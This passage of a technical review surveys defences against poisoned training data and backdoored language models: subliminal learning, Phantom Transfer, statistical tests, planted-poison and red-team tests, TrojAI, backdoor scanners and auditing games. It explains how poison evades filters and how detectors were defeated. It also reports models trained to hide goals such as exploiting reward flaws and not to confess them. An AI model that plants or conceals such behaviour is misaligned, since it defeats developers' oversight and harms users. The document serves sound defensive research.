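| Correct labels, 10% | 52.1% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The new method was the only one that worked in all eight cases, though inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in six. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

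The method takes an enormous amount of compute, since Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks for each experiment. The assumption also failed in one experiment with 5% poison. Half of the dataset contained so much poison that one more poisoned image made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets fixed the problem, but Khaddaj and colleagues diagnosed it by checking how models responded to images the researchers knew were poisoned, which a real defender can't do.

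The method would also remove images from a clean dataset, because a clean dataset has a strongest feature too. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, at most 750 of the 5,000 images it removes can be poisoned. A poisoner who accepts a modest effect could also choose a trigger weaker than the strongest natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the natural feature would then make a better backdoor, so a defence has no reason to single out the planted one. But a developer does have a reason, because somebody planted that trigger and presumably intends to use it.

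The claim that triggers are indistinguishable from natural features also need not hold when the defender has clean data for comparison. A defender with an untouched collection of cat photographs could count the hats in both collections and notice the excess in the poisoned one.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, the training data have no visible connection to the behaviour they cause. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student, fine-tuned only on lists like "654, 823, 571", often names the cat as its favourite animal.

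The effect depends heavily on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) trained two students on the same million sequences from a Qwen model that favoured cats. The student that started from the same Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. The one that started from Llama, another company's model, did so in only a few per cent, up from none of 1,000 before training.

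A toy experiment by Cloud and colleagues, which Feng and colleagues repeated, shows why the starting weights matter. A teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits and has three extra outputs that are left untrained. A student network starts with the same initial weights and learns only to match those extra outputs on images of pure noise. The student ends up recognising digits, though it was never trained on one. According to Cloud and colleagues, when the starting weights are identical, a small step that makes the student imitate the teacher on any task also tends to move it towards the teacher on other tasks.

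*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect in language models to a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activations. The instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like such a vector. It makes the teacher favour cats when the subject is animals and slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks when the subject is numbers. A student that learns to imitate the teacher's number sequences acquires a similar vector, and with it the preference for cats. Removing the vector while the teacher wrote the sequences almost stopped the preference from spreading. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, which would explain why a student with a different starting model learns so little.

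The evidence in each sequence is faint. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that it lies in the 5% to 18% of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of sequences, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), which treats the student's task as recovering a signal from noise. The coin comparison holds here too, since going over the same tosses again provides no new evidence about the coin. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, larger students that went through the same 10,000 sequences 40 times acquired less of the preference than students that saw 25,800 different sequences twice. (A larger student here is one whose fine-tuning could change more of the model.)

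Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts how a model's weights can change, and found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights freely. The effect also depended on context. One student named the wolf 50% of the time with its standard opening instruction and 13% of the time without it, against 9% before training. Feng and colleagues attribute the LoRA result partly to using one learning rate for every setting. In their tests with 25,800 sequences, a student named the cat 3% of the time after unrestricted fine-tuning and 87% of the time after the most restricted kind of LoRA. With 500,000 sequences, unrestricted fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly.

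The same data can therefore be nearly harmless in one training run and harmful in another, and no anomaly score computed from the data alone can distinguish the two cases.

Most of these experiments involve simple preferences. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard method worked on only one of four models and failed to pass on the more complex belief that AI is superior to humans. But Feng and colleagues repeated an experiment in which students picked up a backdoor that made them answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Those students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each token, which carry much more information than the numbers themselves.

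A related method, logit-linear selection, only filters existing data. It starts with pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer, and keeps, for example, the pairs that are most likely under a model instructed to love owls. Student models trained on those pairs come to favour owls. The pairs themselves are unaltered, so the bias comes entirely from which ones are kept.

### Phantom Transfer

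Draganov and colleagues also tested filters against Phantom Transfer, their attack that spreads admiration for a target through short, ordinary-looking answers. They gave some filters no information about the attack and gave others the target and the method. The table shows the share of examples flagged, with ranges across four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom.

| Data | Word-frequency filter | Language-model judge |
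|---|---|---|
| Poison marked with "BadMagick" | 100% | 100% |
| Clean short answers | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Phantom Transfer, filter not told of the attack | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Phantom Transfer, filter told of the attack | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |

The judge did no better than the word-frequency filter. It caught all the marked poison but flagged a smaller share of the subtle poison than of the clean answers.

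Draganov and colleagues then trained models on the data that remained after filtering. The table below shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target when asked for its favourite religion, leader or country. Models trained on clean data almost never named it. "Paraphrasing" means that a different language model rewrote every answer in the training data.

| Target | Random 10% removed | Judge told of the attack | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Isolation forest | Paraphrasing |
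|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 56% | 72% | 56% | 50% | 32% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 64% | 78% | 82% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 49% | 65% | 57% | 76% | 22% |
| UK | 36% | 32% | 30% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Paraphrasing more than halved the rate for three of the four targets, although Draganov and colleagues describe its effect as marginal. It did not reliably stop the attack, and the rate went up for the fourth target, the United Kingdom.

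The four representation-based tests were unlikely to detect the poison in this experiment. Every example in the main tests was poisoned, so there was no clean majority for the poisoned examples to differ from. The representations also came from a separate, general-purpose text encoder, not from a model trained on the poison, so training could not amplify the difference. The results show that these tests fail in this setting, but they are weaker evidence of how the tests would perform on a dataset that is 5% poisoned.

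Unlike subliminal learning through numbers, Phantom Transfer works between unrelated models. Poison written by Google's Gemma 3 affected OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as well as Llama and Qwen students. This suggests that the text contains associations that many models share. A reader who knows the target can spot some of them. One of the pro-British answers that the informed judge removed listed things people forget to buy for a party, including "bin liners" where an American would write "trash bags". Many other answers, such as a temperature conversion, contain nothing a reader could object to.

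A stricter judge finds more of these traces. Feng and colleagues searched for words that hint at Catholicism, such as "grace" and "reverence", and found them in about 1 in 200 of the pro-Catholic examples. A newer model given the same instructions as the original judge rejected about half of a sample of the pro-Catholic examples and 2% of the others. When they generated a new dataset and filtered it with the newer judge, students trained on it named Catholicism about half as often. They did only one training run per setting, but the result suggests that part of the effect comes from examples a better filter can catch.

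The share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number, whereas in the gibberish experiments 250 documents were enough at every dataset size. This is probably because a trigger appears only in the poison, so clean data don't contradict it, while a general attitude shows in every answer, so each neutral answer weakens the effect of the poison. The kind of question also mattered, as the model named Catholicism more than half the time with 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended questions, but less than 20% of the time with 5,000 to moderately open ones.

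Draganov and colleagues also audited the trained models. When they asked a pro-Reagan model direct questions, such as what its favourite thing was, a judge model flagged abnormal behaviour in every evaluation, compared with 30% for a clean model. Petri, an automated auditing tool, hardly distinguished the two, and writing the start of the model's answer for it gave mixed results. Both this method and direct questions worked much less well on a backdoored version that favoured Catholicism only when a prompt mentioned Reagan.

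All the poisoned answers were short, which leaves less room for visible traces but also limits the attack to datasets where short answers are normal. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

### Testing a dataset as a whole

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of examples could have come from the same distribution. A common version, as *USAD* (2026) explains, uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. The defender chooses a measure of how similar two examples are and computes

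MMD² = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If A and B follow the same distribution, the three terms cancel apart from chance variation. In the coin example, two tosses have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The average similarity is 0.5 within the fair record, 0.5008 within the altered one, and 0.5 between them, so MMD² is 0.0008. To check whether such a small value could be due to chance, the defender pools the two sets, splits them at random many times, and counts how often MMD² is at least as large.

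With a suitable measure of similarity, MMD can in principle detect any difference between two distributions. In practice, what it detects depends on the similarity measure and the representation that measure uses. Earlier MMD tests had failed to distinguish natural images from images altered to fool a trained classifier. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, succeeded by replacing the standard similarity measure with one computed by a neural network, tuning the test to be as sensitive as possible, and accounting for dependence among the altered images.

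Detection also depends on sample size. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that 50 altered inputs were enough for detection with most datasets and models, but one attack required at least 100 and another went undetected. Those samples consisted entirely of altered inputs, whereas a poisoned training set is usually mostly clean. If a poisoner overwrites one coin toss in 250 instead of one in 25, the bias is a tenth as large, and detecting it equally well takes 100 times as many tosses, a million instead of 10,000.

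The test also needs a reference. A fair coin should land heads half the time, but nobody knows the correct proportions for a collection of text. The defender needs a second dataset that is clean and otherwise matches the first, including in its subjects, its style and the model that wrote it. Developers usually collect new data because they differ from what they already have, so a two-sample test will often find a difference even when there is no poison. Using a sample as the reference also loses some precision. The altered record of coin tosses stands out by 4 standard deviations when compared with the known 50%, but by only 2.8 when compared with another 10,000 tosses.

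In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) show that comparing a poisoned dataset with well-chosen clean answers can reveal its hidden target. They turned each answer in a Phantom Transfer dataset into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the numbers for clean models' answers to the same question, and averaged the differences. They then found the 20 terms in a large vocabulary that were closest to this average. When the clean answers came from the model that had written the poison, those terms included one related to the hidden target 97% of the time, and one related to a given wrong target 7% of the time. With clean answers from other models, the rates were 57% and 11%.

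With a more general vocabulary, the closest words for one pro-British dataset included "telly", "bloke" and "chap". No single answer had to contain these words, because the average reflected a slight bias across thousands of answers. The method often identifies a general subject, such as religion, but not the exact target, and it can't distinguish praise from criticism. It also requires the defender to have the original questions. Jürß and Liò tested it only on fully poisoned datasets with one target each.

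*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents another way to name a hidden trait by searching for a written instruction that reflects it. The search recovered the instruction "Your sole purpose is to deliver maximum suffering to others" from preference data selected to carry a malicious trait.

### Comparing a model before and after training

A defender can also let training add up the faint signals, then compare the trained model with the model from before training, which the developer normally has. This doesn't require a matching clean dataset, but the original model must be free of the problem.

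*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's on the first few words of unrelated text. Adding the difference back into a model's activations makes it write text that resembles the fine-tuning data, so an investigator can see what those data were about. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), researchers who had no access to the training data used the change in the students' weights to identify traits the students had acquired subliminally.

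These comparisons show everything that training changed, including the changes the developer wanted. A lean towards Catholicism should be easy to notice after fine-tuning on short, neutral answers, but much harder after fine-tuning on a large collection of theological writing. The reported successes also involve narrow training data, and a small change may be harder to see in a model that has learned many things at once.

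### Why an alarm does not identify the examples

Suppose a comparison of this kind reveals a direction along which the poisoned answers differ from clean ones by an average of only a tenth of a standard deviation. The average of 5,000 poisoned answers would then lie seven standard errors from the clean average, which is unmistakable. But scoring each answer along that direction and removing the highest scorers would hardly work, because a threshold that flags 5% of clean answers would flag only about 6% of poisoned ones, much like the filters in the Phantom Transfer experiments.

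After an alarm, a developer can narrow the search by testing each supplier or batch separately. In this example, a batch of 1,600 poisoned answers would still stand out by four standard errors, but a batch of 100 would stand out by only one standard error, which often happens by chance. A partly poisoned batch would have to be larger to stand out as much. When the batches are too small to split further, the developer has to keep or discard each one whole, including any clean examples in it.

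## Adversarial testing of datasets compared with outlier tests

A developer who filters a dataset can count the examples the filter removed, but not the poisoned ones it missed. Adversarial testing is used to look for what the filter missed by attacking the data or the filter. The term covers three practices. A planted-poison test mixes known poisoned examples into the data and counts how many the filter finds. In red-teaming, people act as attackers and try to get harmful examples past the filter. Probing looks for bad behaviour in a model already trained on the data.

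### Planting known poison

A planted-poison test has five steps:

1. Choose a kind of poison, such as a rare phrase followed by a harmful answer, and write a few hundred different examples of it.
2. Train a small model on clean data plus these examples to check that they really plant the behaviour.
3. Mix them into the dataset and keep a private list of which they are.
4. Run the filter and count how many of them it flags.
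5. Remove every planted example, including the ones the filter missed, before the real training run.

Suppose the developer plants 300 examples and the filter finds them all. If the filter missed 1% of such examples, its chance of finding all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. With n planted examples and no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3/n.

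| Planted | Missed | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The calculation assumes that the filter catches or misses each example independently. If the developer wrote the 300 examples from ten templates, and the filter finds either all the examples from a template or none, the effective sample size is ten and the upper limit is 26%.

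The number of poisoned examples planted can also change the result, because some tests detect groups of examples. The spectral-signature test removed a backdoor that used 500 images but failed against the same backdoor with 125, so a developer who planted only 500 would have overestimated the test. Planting different numbers in separate copies of the data is safer.

Planted examples can also help estimate how many real poisoned examples remain. If the filter finds 80% of the planted examples, and reviewers confirm that 40 of the other examples it flagged are real poison of the same kind, the dataset probably had about 50, and about 10 are still in it.

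These figures apply only to poison that resembles the planted examples. To check their filters, Draganov and colleagues made two sets of harmless multiple-choice questions whose answers followed a secret code, and mixed each set with an equal number of ordinary questions. A language-model judge that had the code book removed all 1,035 coded examples in each set and no ordinary ones, which puts its miss rate for each code below about 0.3%. But a smaller judge flagged at most 5.8% of the Phantom Transfer examples, even though it was also told exactly how that attack worked.

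*Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) found a similar contrast when it ran ready-made scanners on prompts that contained triggers. A gibberish detector flagged 70% of the prompts in which look-alike characters replaced ordinary letters, and no clean prompts. No scanner flagged more than a few of the prompts whose trigger was an inserted word.

### Red-teaming the filter

In a planted-poison test the poison stays the same whatever the filter does. A red team changes its poison until it gets through:

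1. The developer decides what the team may know about the filter and how much it may add to the data, for example 250 documents.
2. The team builds its own copy of the filter, or guesses at one, and writes poison that scores low.
3. The developer filters a dataset that contains the team's poison.
4. Someone trains a model on what remains and checks whether the harmful behaviour appears.
5. The developer repairs the filter, and people who did not design the repair attack it again.

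The training in step 4 matters because poison can evade a filter by being too weak to affect the model. The adapted backdoors described earlier became less effective as their designers disguised them better.

One successful attack proves that the filter has a gap and usually shows where it is. The published adaptive attacks on outlier tests were effectively red-team exercises, and they broke filters that had looked nearly perfect. A failed attack is much harder to interpret. The red team's attempts are not a random sample of what real attackers will try, so the 3/n rule doesn't apply, and a team's failure after a week is weak evidence that an attacker with a year would also fail.

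### Measuring what an example does to the model

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, proposed the early spam-filter method, mentioned at the start, that measures harm directly. They were defending against the dictionary attack, a version of the word-stuffed spam described earlier in which each email contains nearly 100,000 English words. About 100 such emails in a training set of 10,000 were enough to make the filter useless. Their rule, reject on negative impact, tests each new email as follows:

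1. Draw 20 training emails and 50 test emails at random from an existing pool.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails, and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
3. Count how many more test emails the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with four more draws, and reject the new email if the average damage is large.

Adding a dictionary-attack email to the training data reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while adding an ordinary spam email reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these two values detected every attack email in 15 tests of each of seven attack variants and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages.

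The rule failed against a focused attack, in which the spammer uses words they expect in a particular future email, such as a competitor's bid. The damage shows only when that email arrives, and the test set may contain nothing like it. A backdoor also escapes because the developer's test set does not contain the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models. The models' average accuracy on four standard tests stayed within roughly 2.5% of that of clean versions. Scores on one of the four, a test of truthfulness, moved by up to 10%, so the right test can sometimes reveal that something has changed, but not which examples caused it.

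The rule needs at least five extra training runs per example. That takes little compute for a word-counting spam filter with 20 emails, but 10 million documents would require at least 50 million runs. The rule also works partly because the training set is small, since one document among 10 million can't noticeably change a language model the way one email among 21 can change a spam filter.

Influence estimates avoid the retraining. They use calculus to predict how the loss on a test example t would change if the developer removed a training example z:

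predicted change = (1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss on one example, which describes how that loss changes with each of the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how sharply the average loss curves as the parameters move in each direction.

Suppose the weather service's model has one parameter, the temperature it predicts for every day, and its loss is half the squared error, so H is 1. It trains on 100 readings, 99 of which average 24 °C, plus the false reading of 75 °C, so it predicts 24.51 °C. On a test day of 20 °C, the gradient of the loss is 4.51, and the gradient for the false reading is −50.49. The predicted change in the test loss from removing the false reading is 4.51 × (−50.49) / 100 = −2.28. Removing the reading and retraining changes the test loss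 by −2.17.

The estimates are much rougher for neural networks. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so developers have to approximate it, and computing a gradient for every training example takes about as much compute as another round of training on the data. The estimates can also understate the effect of a group of similar poisoned documents. A model that has fitted 250 of them well has a small gradient on each, so each one seems to matter little.

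Influence estimates also cannot detect a backdoor if no test example contains the trigger. But if a developer has already seen the model give a harmful answer, they can use that answer as t and rank the training examples by how much each contributed to it. The method is therefore more useful for tracing a known problem than for screening a dataset.

### Probing a trained model for backdoors

Probing usually goes like this:

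1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Obtain a comparison model, either the one from before this training or one trained on similar data that the developer believes to be clean.
3. Search both for signs of a backdoor, for instance by trying many possible triggers.
4. Count a sign as evidence only if the comparison model does not show it.

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a long competition of this kind called TrojAI, which began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Research teams received models, some with backdoors and some without, and used them to build detectors. NIST then ran the detectors on models the teams never saw. Because teams could submit about twice a day, they could gradually tune a detector to the hidden models, so the organisers kept another hidden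 set to check for this.

Two approaches emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, so it is an outlier test on models instead of data. It worked best on small models when the teams had other models to compare them with. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. It needs more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models got larger.

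Results varied with the attack. In one round, which used models that classify Android apps as safe or malicious, the best existing detector the organisers tried had an AUROC of 0.87 overall but 0.62 against the hardest attack (0.5 is chance). Detectors designed for images often failed on language. The programme also found natural backdoors like those described earlier, so a detector can find a real weakness that isn't the result of sabotage. Reese and colleagues conclude that the traditional methods are computationally infeasible for large language models because there are too many possible inputs.

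Newer methods reduce the number of inputs to search. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that exploits memorisation. A backdoored model tends to reproduce fragments of its poisoned training data, sometimes including the trigger, when prompted with the special markers that normally frame a conversation. The scanner collects these fragments and looks for strings that dominate the model's attention and make its output almost fixed. An approximate match is often enough, because part of a trigger can frequently activate the backdoor.

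The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With only 13 clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21%, by the same calculation as for planted poison. The scanner is less reliable when the backdoor produces varied output, such as insecure code. Memorisation is also a weak clue when the trigger is a topic. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 unprompted outputs from a model with such a backdoor was related to the backdoor.

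Hughes and colleagues tested a more direct search, for a defender who knows which behaviour to worry about but has no training data. They added each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 prompts, which required about 3.6 million answers per model, and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. The researchers had made the search somewhat easier by including the trigger in the list of candidates.

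False alarms came mostly from jailbreaks, inputs that make a model misbehave although nobody planted them. In one model, meant to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. Methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one and repeatedly found jailbreaks instead. Measuring how each token changes the model's internal sensitivity removed most of these false alarms.

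If the original model is available, a defender can look at what training changed. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) subtracted the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, found the main directions of the difference and translated them into words. A word that named the hidden behaviour appeared among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. However, the researchers knew which word to look for, and a real auditor would not.

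They also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. Some apparent detections also appeared in the controls. One method ranked the trigger just as high in a model without a backdoor, because both models had learned to recognize that word. A developer without such controls could easily have mistaken this ranking for evidence of a backdoor.

Petrowitsch and colleagues then tried to evade the detectors, and each detector failed at least once. Penalising the model during training for any trace of the backdoor on ordinary text defeated the detectors that compare outputs or activations, and rearranging the model's internal units defeated those that compare weights. Both evasion methods require control over the training or the finished model, so someone who can only supply data can't use them directly. Probing is therefore more trustworthy for a developer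 who trained the model than for one who downloaded it.

Shared benchmarks make such results easier to compare. *BackdoorLLM* (2024) provides attacks on six language models and mainly measures how often the attacks succeed. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested a monitor on some of its backdoors and on a set of other poisoned models. They report that the monitor, which checks for activations along the changed directions, stopped up to 100% of triggered requests, with a false-positive rate below 1%.

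### Auditing games

A developer often doesn't know which behaviour to look for. Auditing games test this harder case by asking investigators to discover what is wrong with a model. In the best-known game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), three of four teams found the model's hidden aim of exploiting flaws in its reward system. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one model and four teams, and the game can't be repeated with investigators who already know the answer.

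Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the people with an AI investigator so they could repeat the game. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a bias towards Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The investigator could chat with a model, use one additional tool, and make ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

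| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many automatically written openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Summaries from the auditing tool Petri | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

The last tool did harm partly because it made models report faults they didn't have, which the investigator then investigated. The training method mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over the tools, success was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure a false-alarm rate. In practice, ten guesses per run would produce many wrong accusations.

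The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one would probably do better. The target behaviours also came from thousands of training examples, and a backdoor that needs an exact trigger could be harder to find, as one was in the Phantom Transfer audits.

### The methods compared

In the table, a positive result means that the method reports a problem.

| | Outlier test | Planted poison | Red team | Probing |
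|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The data, and sometimes a trusted set or a trained model | The data, the filter and a sample of the feared poison | The filter or a copy, and a way to train models | A trained model, usually its weights, and preferably a clean comparison |
| Stage | Before training, or between two runs | Before training | Before the filter goes into use | After a trial run or the real one |
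| Cost | Low, though some scores need an extra training run | Low: a few hundred examples and a small trial run | High: skilled people and repeated training | From a few conversations to millions of answers, plus training |
| A positive result shows | An example is unusual | The filter misses some poison of this kind | At least one attack works | The model has a weakness, but rarely which examples caused it |
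| A negative result shows | No example crossed the threshold | The miss rate for this kind is below about 3/n | This team failed with this budget | This search found nothing |
| False positives | Rare but clean examples | Planted examples that would not have worked | Poison that passes but has no effect | Jailbreaks, natural triggers, ordinary effects of training |
| Poison missed | Poison with ordinary scores | Kinds that nobody planted | Attacks that the team did not think of | Triggers nobody tried and behaviours nobody looked for |

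Only the outlier test produces a list of examples to remove, so the others can't replace it. It is usually the best choice for accidental errors, because nobody is adapting them to evade it, though ideally a person reviews the examples it flags. It is often the only practical way to examine every document in a very large collection.

Planting poison in a dataset to test a filter takes little effort, so developers have little excuse for relying on a filter they haven't tested this way. Red-teaming makes sense when an attacker could learn which filter the developer uses and a successful attack would do serious harm.

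Probing is particularly suitable for small fine-tuning datasets. Training takes little computation, the original model is available for comparison, and the method can reveal poison even when no single example looks unusual. Probing is harder to use before a large pre-training run. The smallest models in the gibberish experiments trained on about a twentieth as much text as the largest. A random twentieth of the data for a trial model that small would contain only about 12 of 250 poisoned documents, and even 100 were too few to plant the backdoor. Training the trial model on all the data would include every poisoned document and use about a twentieth as much computation as the full run, but the experiments did not train small models on that much text.

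### Calibrating an outlier test

Planted poison can also help a developer choose a threshold. Suppose a dataset has 10 million documents, and the developer plants 300 gibberish documents with a trigger. A strict threshold catches 297 of them and flags 5% of everything else, or 500,000 documents. A looser one catches 240 and flags 0.5%, or 50,000. Since real poison is rare, nearly all of the other flagged documents are false positives.

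The looser threshold may be the better choice. It misses 20% of the planted examples, or at worst about 24% allowing for chance. If an attacker adds 250 such documents, about 50 to 60 will get through, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant the backdoor. The stricter threshold would remove ten times as much clean text for no clear benefit against this attack. If an attacker submits 1,000 documents, however, about 200 to 240 will get through the looser threshold, so the developer also has to decide how large an attack to prepare for.

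After choosing a threshold, the developer should test it on newly planted examples, because a threshold tuned to one batch will look better on that batch than on others. TrojAI's second hidden set served the same purpose. A threshold set on a small clean sample can also miss its target false-positive rate. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used 50 clean prompts to set a detector's threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, but the actual rate on further clean prompts was between 5.2% and 7.6%.

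### Relying on records of origin

Because all these tests can miss so much, a developer might rely mainly on provenance, the records of where data came from and who has changed them. The strongest argument for provenance is that it can exclude poisoned examples even if they look and act like clean ones. A developer who refuses data from unknown suppliers keeps out their Phantom Transfer examples as reliably as their gibberish. Knowing how a filter computes its scores also doesn't help an attacker, who must instead deceive or break into a supplier the developer trusts.

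Records also make other tests more useful. If probing reveals a backdoor, the developer can retrain the model, leaving out one supplier's data at a time, and see when the backdoor disappears, even if nobody can recognise the individual poisoned examples. Retraining this way is often the best available remedy, since Reese and colleagues say that nobody has solved the problem of removing a backdoor from a finished model without damaging the model.

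But records of origin can't show that the data were good to begin with, and a trusted employee can poison a dataset and sign it correctly. For data written by a language model, the record would also need to include the instructions the model received and the model's own history. A record that named only the model behind the Phantom Transfer answers would have looked fine.

Scale is the other limit. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public datasets and outside models that AI development depends on. A company that fine-tunes a model on 10,000 examples from two contractors can investigate both, but one that trains on the open web mostly knows only each page's address and the date it was copied. If it kept only text from sources it had checked, it would lose much of the informal and minority writing that outlier filters already tend to remove.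 It therefore still needs to examine the content. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of origin with tests of whole datasets and audits of the trained model, and Reese and colleagues also advise against relying on a single safeguard.
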